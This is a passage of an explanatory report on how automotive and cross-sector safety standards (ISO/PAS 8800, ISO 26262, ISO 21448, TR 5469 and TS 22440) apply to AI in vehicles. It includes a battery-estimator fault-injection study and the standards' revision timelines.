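| Legal | A court orders the carmaker to pay damages | Buy insurance |
| Reputational | Buyers lose confidence in the brand | Launch in one town first |
| Fairness | The detector misses wheelchair users more often | Collect more images of them |
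| Commercial, positive | Smoother braking attracts customers | Bring the launch forward |

Insurance is a good treatment for the legal entry, but it does not reduce the danger to the pedestrian, and the event would still be ASIL D.

The fairness entry is harder to obtain from a HARA. Suppose 5 percent of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and the detector finds 90 percent of them and 99.5 percent of everyone else. It then finds 99.0 percent of all pedestrians, which meets a 99 percent target, but it misses wheelchair users twenty times as often as other people. The event "missed pedestrian" gets the same rating whoever the pedestrian is, so the ASIL doesn't reflect this difference. Engineers could find it through ISO 21448, but only if they think to examine wheelchairs as a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance in which a functional insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour.

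Each organization defines its own criteria for scoring entries in its risk register, so two carmakers can score the same collision differently, and an engineer can't use either score to determine how much redundancy the brakes need. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO/IEC 23894 gives a rule for converting an ASIL into a register score. A carmaker has to connect the two itself, for instance by linking every register entry that involves injury to the matching event in the HARA.

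### Coordination on terms and risk

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle standards, mainly ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Engineers do that analysis for the vehicle and pass the resulting requirements to the AI developers. In Hawkins's road sign example, the engineers decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. The network must then detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95 percent of video frames.

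*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects to this division of work. It argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI, and that no one has done this for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. Hawkins's example does little to answer the objection, since he gives neither the permitted number of misses nor the calculation that leads from it to 95 percent.

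The division explains why ISO/PAS 8800's table of related publications omits ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes risk analysis, so a guide to that subject would add little. The table lists three automotive documents and two from SC 42, ISO/IEC 22989 and TR 5469. ISO also recommends other SC 42 documents as additional guidance, and a team with the wheelchair problem could consult the examples it gives, which are reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks.

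There is less evidence that SC 32 influenced SC 42's risk guidance, ISO/IEC 23894. Its foreword names only SC 42 as the preparing committee. But forewords normally name just the responsible committee, and the liaison with SC 32 was more than two years old when the guidance was published, so SC 32 may have commented on it.

SC 42's vocabulary is changing. BSI lists ISO/IEC 22989 as current but under review, and the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2025), held a public enquiry until November 2025 on a draft amendment about generative AI. The French edition, ISO/IEC's *Technologies de l'information* (2022), has carried the label "horizontal document" since at least its corrected version of December 2025. The label is for documents that many committees need for consistency. ISO/IEC 23894 is published, and its catalogue entry lists no revision under way.

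SC 32 is meanwhile preparing its own vocabulary. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and on 7 October it registered a project for an International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define the terms for an ISO 8800 series. The project's published scope does not mention ISO/IEC 22989. SC 32 could keep the present rule or settle its own meanings for words such as "validation" in the new standard. An International Standard needs wider agreement than a PAS, so any differences that remain in it will be harder to remove later.

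## ISO/PAS 8800 for vehicles and ISO/IEC TS 22440 for all sectors

Carmakers can use ISO/PAS 8800 until SC 32 finishes the ISO 8800 series. It turns ideas from TR 5469 into requirements, as TS 22440 will. TS 22440 is meant for every sector, so an AI system in a car could fall under both documents.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 works

ISO/PAS 8800 extends two existing road-vehicle standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a flipped bit in the memory that holds the weights of a neural network used for braking. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, such as a network that fails to detect an unusual pedestrian.

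ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 doesn't, because ISO 21448 is limited to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. The unit doesn't have to recognize anything on the road, so ISO 21448 doesn't apply to it.

ISO/PAS 8800 partly covers AI outside the car. If a roadside camera reports pedestrians to passing vehicles, carmakers have to consider how its mistakes could affect the car, but the document does not govern the camera's development. ISO leaves that to guidance from the camera's own sector and offers ISO/PAS 8800 as a reference where none exists.

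The work follows a life cycle based on the one in ISO 26262. For the braking car it would go roughly like this:

1. Vehicle engineers complete the hazard analysis and give the pedestrian detector a safety requirement, such as a limit on how many pedestrians it may miss.
2. AI engineers define the range of inputs, including light, weather and distance, and set measurable targets for the network within that range.
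3. They choose an architecture and build the data sets, which have their own life cycle and their own safety analysis.
4. They test the network, trace its errors to their causes, and change the data, the network or the requirements.
5. They argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep re-evaluating the argument with data from the road once the car is on sale.

Engineers use a causal model to derive the requirements. Suppose the training data contains few night images, so the network misses a pedestrian in the dark and the car doesn't brake. Engineers can work backwards from the collision to derive one requirement for the network's performance at night and another for the number of night images.

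Sometimes the network can't meet its requirements, and the vehicle engineers have to compensate. According to Skoglund and colleagues, the engineers can restrict the conditions in which the function operates, or add redundancy or a different kind of sensor.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project needs its own assurance argument, because the document has no fixed list of tests that every AI system must pass. ISO says AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. An annex of about 14 pages shows how to structure the argument, and gives engineers far more help with this than TR 5469 does. But two carmakers can both follow the document and accept quite different evidence, so the result depends a lot on who assesses the argument.

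### What ISO/PAS 8800 took from TR 5469

ISO considers many of the concepts in TR 5469 applicable to road vehicles and names four topics that ISO/PAS 8800 adapts.

| Topic | Where ISO/PAS 8800 covers it | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related properties | Annex D | Does the detector stay reliable when the image is noisy? |
| Virtual and physical testing | Clause 12.5.5 | Which tests can engineers run in simulation? |
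| Confidence in AI development frameworks | Clause 15.4 | Could a bug in the training library spoil the network? |
| Redundancy patterns | Clause 10 and Annex G | Should a conventional monitor back up the network? |

The borrowing probably began before TR 5469 came out in January 2024. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements* reproduces the SC 65A proposal for what became TS 22440, including its remark that ISO/PAS 8800 took inspiration from TR 5469. The proposal almost certainly dates from 2023, because the resulting project had reached a working draft by May 2024. If so, SC 32's experts must have used a draft of TR 5469, which they could have obtained through the liaison or from a colleague who worked on both documents.

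ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't use the usage levels or the technology classes, but ISO explains how they relate to it. AI for which ISO 26262 is sufficient corresponds to Class I. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that provides a vehicle function or acts as a safety mechanism, which corresponds to usage levels A1, A2 and C. Level D is presumably absent because AI that cannot affect safety has no safety requirements.

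Without the classes, carmakers don't have to argue about whether a camera network belongs in Class II or Class III. But they also lose the explicit warning that no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A team with a network that would fall in Class III has to discover this itself, when it can't complete a convincing assurance argument.

### AI that only helps to build the car

ISO's list also omits levels B1 and B2, which are for AI used only as a development tool. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on software tools, but it mainly covers tools for building AI, such as the library used to train a network. The document's scope excludes specific guidelines for tools that use AI.

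If an AI assistant writes the conventional code that decides when a car brakes, the finished code contains no AI, so engineers verify it under ISO 26262 like any other code. ISO 26262 also has rules for judging whether a tool's error could reach the product and how likely the team is to notice it. These rules suit compilers better than AI assistants, which may give different outputs for the same input.

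TR 5469 has levels for AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions, but no requirements. TS 22440 could provide requirements, since its scope includes this use.

### A battery estimator under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

Skoglund and colleagues applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to an AI system that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, meaning the percentage of its capacity that is left. If the estimate is too low, the charger may keep charging a full battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

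Skoglund and colleagues pair the AI with a conventional monitor, which reads voltage and temperature and can block the AI's estimate. The monitor is much simpler than the network, so engineers can develop it to a high integrity level. The monitor would relieve the AI of all safety requirements only if it could intervene in every failure, but in this design it handles only some of them. Skoglund and colleagues reviewed the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262 and assigned three tasks to the AI side: detecting a frozen or oscillating signal during operation, checking the AI's output against test patterns, and responding properly to inputs outside the valid range.

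The documents divide the work as follows.

| Step | Document |
|---|---|
| Identify and rate the overheating hazard | ISO 26262 |
| Develop and test the monitor | ISO 26262 |
| Write the code that scales the sensor readings | ISO 26262 |
| Derive safety requirements for the estimator | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Check that the training data is representative | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Test how the network responds to faulty readings | ISO/PAS 8800, with a test method that ISO 26262 also uses |
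| Check in service that the training assumptions still hold | ISO/PAS 8800 |

ISO 21448 is not in the table because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras. Skoglund and colleagues don't use TR 5469 either. Its scheme would probably put the network at level A1, or at level C if the monitor caught every dangerous failure.

For the experiment, Skoglund and colleagues used a network that other researchers had trained on six discharge cycles of a lithium-ion cell. It takes 300 successive values of voltage, current and temperature, all scaled to between 0 and 1, and returns one estimate. The software stores each value as 64 bits. Skoglund and colleagues fixed a single bit at 0 or at 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the estimates with those from clean data. They did this for 62 bits of each input, giving 372 combinations of input, bit and fixed value.

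The effect of a stuck bit depends on its position and on the value. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, which scales the number by a power of two. Fixing bit 11 at 1 does not change 0.8, in which that bit is already 1, but turns 0.4 into 1.6. The fault in bit 11 of the voltage therefore distorted the estimates only below about 44 percent charge, once the scaled voltage had dropped below 0.5.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by current and then temperature faults. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data the most, yet these temperature faults changed the estimates least. Engineers therefore can't predict the size of a network's error from how much a fault distorts its input.

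A simple range check would catch some of these faults, such as a value of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If bit 3 is stuck at 0 instead, 0.4 becomes practically zero. That is a valid value, so engineers would need to compare it with other sensors or earlier readings to detect the fault.

The experiment supports the case for a monitor, but Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work. They also had only discharge data, although the worst hazard arises during charging. Stuck sensor values are an old problem that ISO 26262 already lists. The experiment doesn't address whether six cycles of training data are enough for a battery that ages and gets cold, a newer question that falls under ISO/PAS 8800.

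### The three parts of TS 22440

TS 22440 started as a single document. SC 65A's proposal gave the reason: the existing cross-sector standards on functional safety do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt. On 6 May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the single project closed. The same day, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme as one of three parts:

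- Part 1 contains requirements.
- Part 2 contains guidance.
- Part 3 contains examples of application.

All three parts cover the same uses of AI as TR 5469. BSI says they also discuss, in general terms, how security threats can affect safety. The published scopes do not mention TR 5469's usage levels or technology classes, so it is unclear whether Part 1 keeps them.

The change from a report to a specification matters most for Part 1, because an assessor will be able to check a product against each requirement and record any it fails.

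Little information about the drafting is public. Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, described it briefly just before the group met in Sydney that October. He heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and writes as someone involved in the work. He wrote that the direction was to explain functional safety management to AI developers, including how to manage requirements and configurations and prove that a concept is valid. He also wrote that he had no further information on how makers of self-driving cars justify what they sell. He works in a different industry, so this is weak evidence about what the group as a whole knew.

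Part 3 is the furthest along in the public records. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The latest recorded step for Parts 1 and 2 is still their registration in May 2024, but those records are probably out of date because JWG 4 planned to ballot the whole series.

In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1 set out a plan for SC 42, SC 65A and the European committee JTC 21 to hold two joint ballots within 12 months, one on the committee draft and one on the draft Technical Specification. The record for Part 3 shows only the committee draft stage, so the series may be behind schedule. All three committees vote on the same text in a joint ballot, so Europe is less likely to write a different one.

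By about autumn 2028, JWG 4 wants to publish the series and start discussing a second edition, possibly as an International Standard. It also expects to publish TS 25223, its specification on measuring uncertainty in AI systems, by then.

SC 42's joint group with the health informatics committee is looking into whether TS 22440 needs healthcare-specific requirements, but the plan describes no similar work for cars.

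### Which document applies to a vehicle

DIN describes TS 22440 as intended for use "in conjunction with applicable functional safety standards" but does not name any. ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are both functional safety standards. Until the committees publish the text, there are at least three ways to read the phrase. A supplier might sell the same battery estimator to carmakers and warehouse robot makers.

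| Reading | Estimator in a car | Estimator in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable" includes ISO 26262 | ISO/PAS 8800 and TS 22440 | TS 22440 |
| A sector's own AI document takes precedence | ISO/PAS 8800 | TS 22440 |
| TS 22440 fills gaps in a sector's AI document | ISO/PAS 8800, with TS 22440 for matters such as AI tools | TS 22440 |

If both documents apply in full to cars, the supplier can build one process around TS 22440 and add whatever carmakers need under ISO/PAS 8800, but it would have to resolve any conflict between the two. If ISO/PAS 8800 takes precedence, the supplier avoids such conflicts but has to prepare separate safety arguments for its two groups of customers. If TS 22440 only fills gaps, the car version changes little, except that the supplier would have to justify any AI tools it used to develop the estimator.

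For the estimator itself, ISO/PAS 8800 most plausibly takes precedence. Carmakers already use ISO 26262 in place of IEC 61508, the general standard it adapts. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardization, places TR 5469 within the scope of IEC 61508 and mentions a separate report for automotive applications. For AI tools, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out, it makes more sense to read ISO/IEC TS 22440 as filling the gap. However, the literal wording favours including ISO 26262, and SC 65A's proposal gives autonomous vehicles as an example of safety-critical AI. A careful supplier would ask each customer to specify in the contract which documents apply.

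Under any of these readings, the supplier can't give both customers the same file. It can reuse the stuck-bit tests if the software and hardware are identical, but it may not be able to reuse the evidence about training data, because a car battery has to work at minus 20 degrees, while a warehouse robot stays indoors and may charge in short bursts. The required integrity also differs, since carmakers use ASILs and IEC 61508 uses SILs, and there is no official conversion between them.

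ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a component for assumed requirements, and the carmaker then checks whether the assumptions hold for its vehicle. But the carmaker still has to complete the assurance argument, because under ISO/PAS 8800 that argument is specific to the project.

None of these documents is law, but a contract or regulation can make the requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 binding, and those in TS 22440 once it is published. TR 5469 contains no requirements.

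### Revisions under way

ISO (2026) lists proposals dated 10 February for a two-part Publicly Available Specification to succeed ISO/PAS 8800. By 3 March ISO had received a proposal to make Part 1 an International Standard instead, and on 16 March it recorded the February proposal for Part 2 as abandoned.

The new Part 2 joined the work programme on 7 October, together with Part 1, which covers vocabulary. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, it will contain the AI safety life cycle and general requirements for all types of AI. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning.

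This could leave a gap, since ISO/PAS 8800 is mainly about machine learning. On ISO's usual three-year timetable, Parts 1 and 2 would come out in late 2029. ISO's rules limit a Publicly Available Specification to six years, so ISO/PAS 8800 can last only until December 2030. That would leave SC 32 about a year to publish a part on machine learning before its current guidance on data sets and network testing expires.

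WG 14 is also preparing a Technical Report, ISO/TR 25026, listed in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The report might help engineers choose targets for a network.

ISO 26262 is also under revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* shows that the part on production and operation became a new project in October 2024, and ISO reports that the comment period on a second working draft of Part 1 closed in March 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. SC 32 could use that annex for the new edition, and the ISO 8800 series would then need fewer adaptations of ISO 26262.

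ISO published ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, in 2025. It was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems, so SC 32 will have to update the annex when the ISO 8800 series replaces ISO/PAS 8800.
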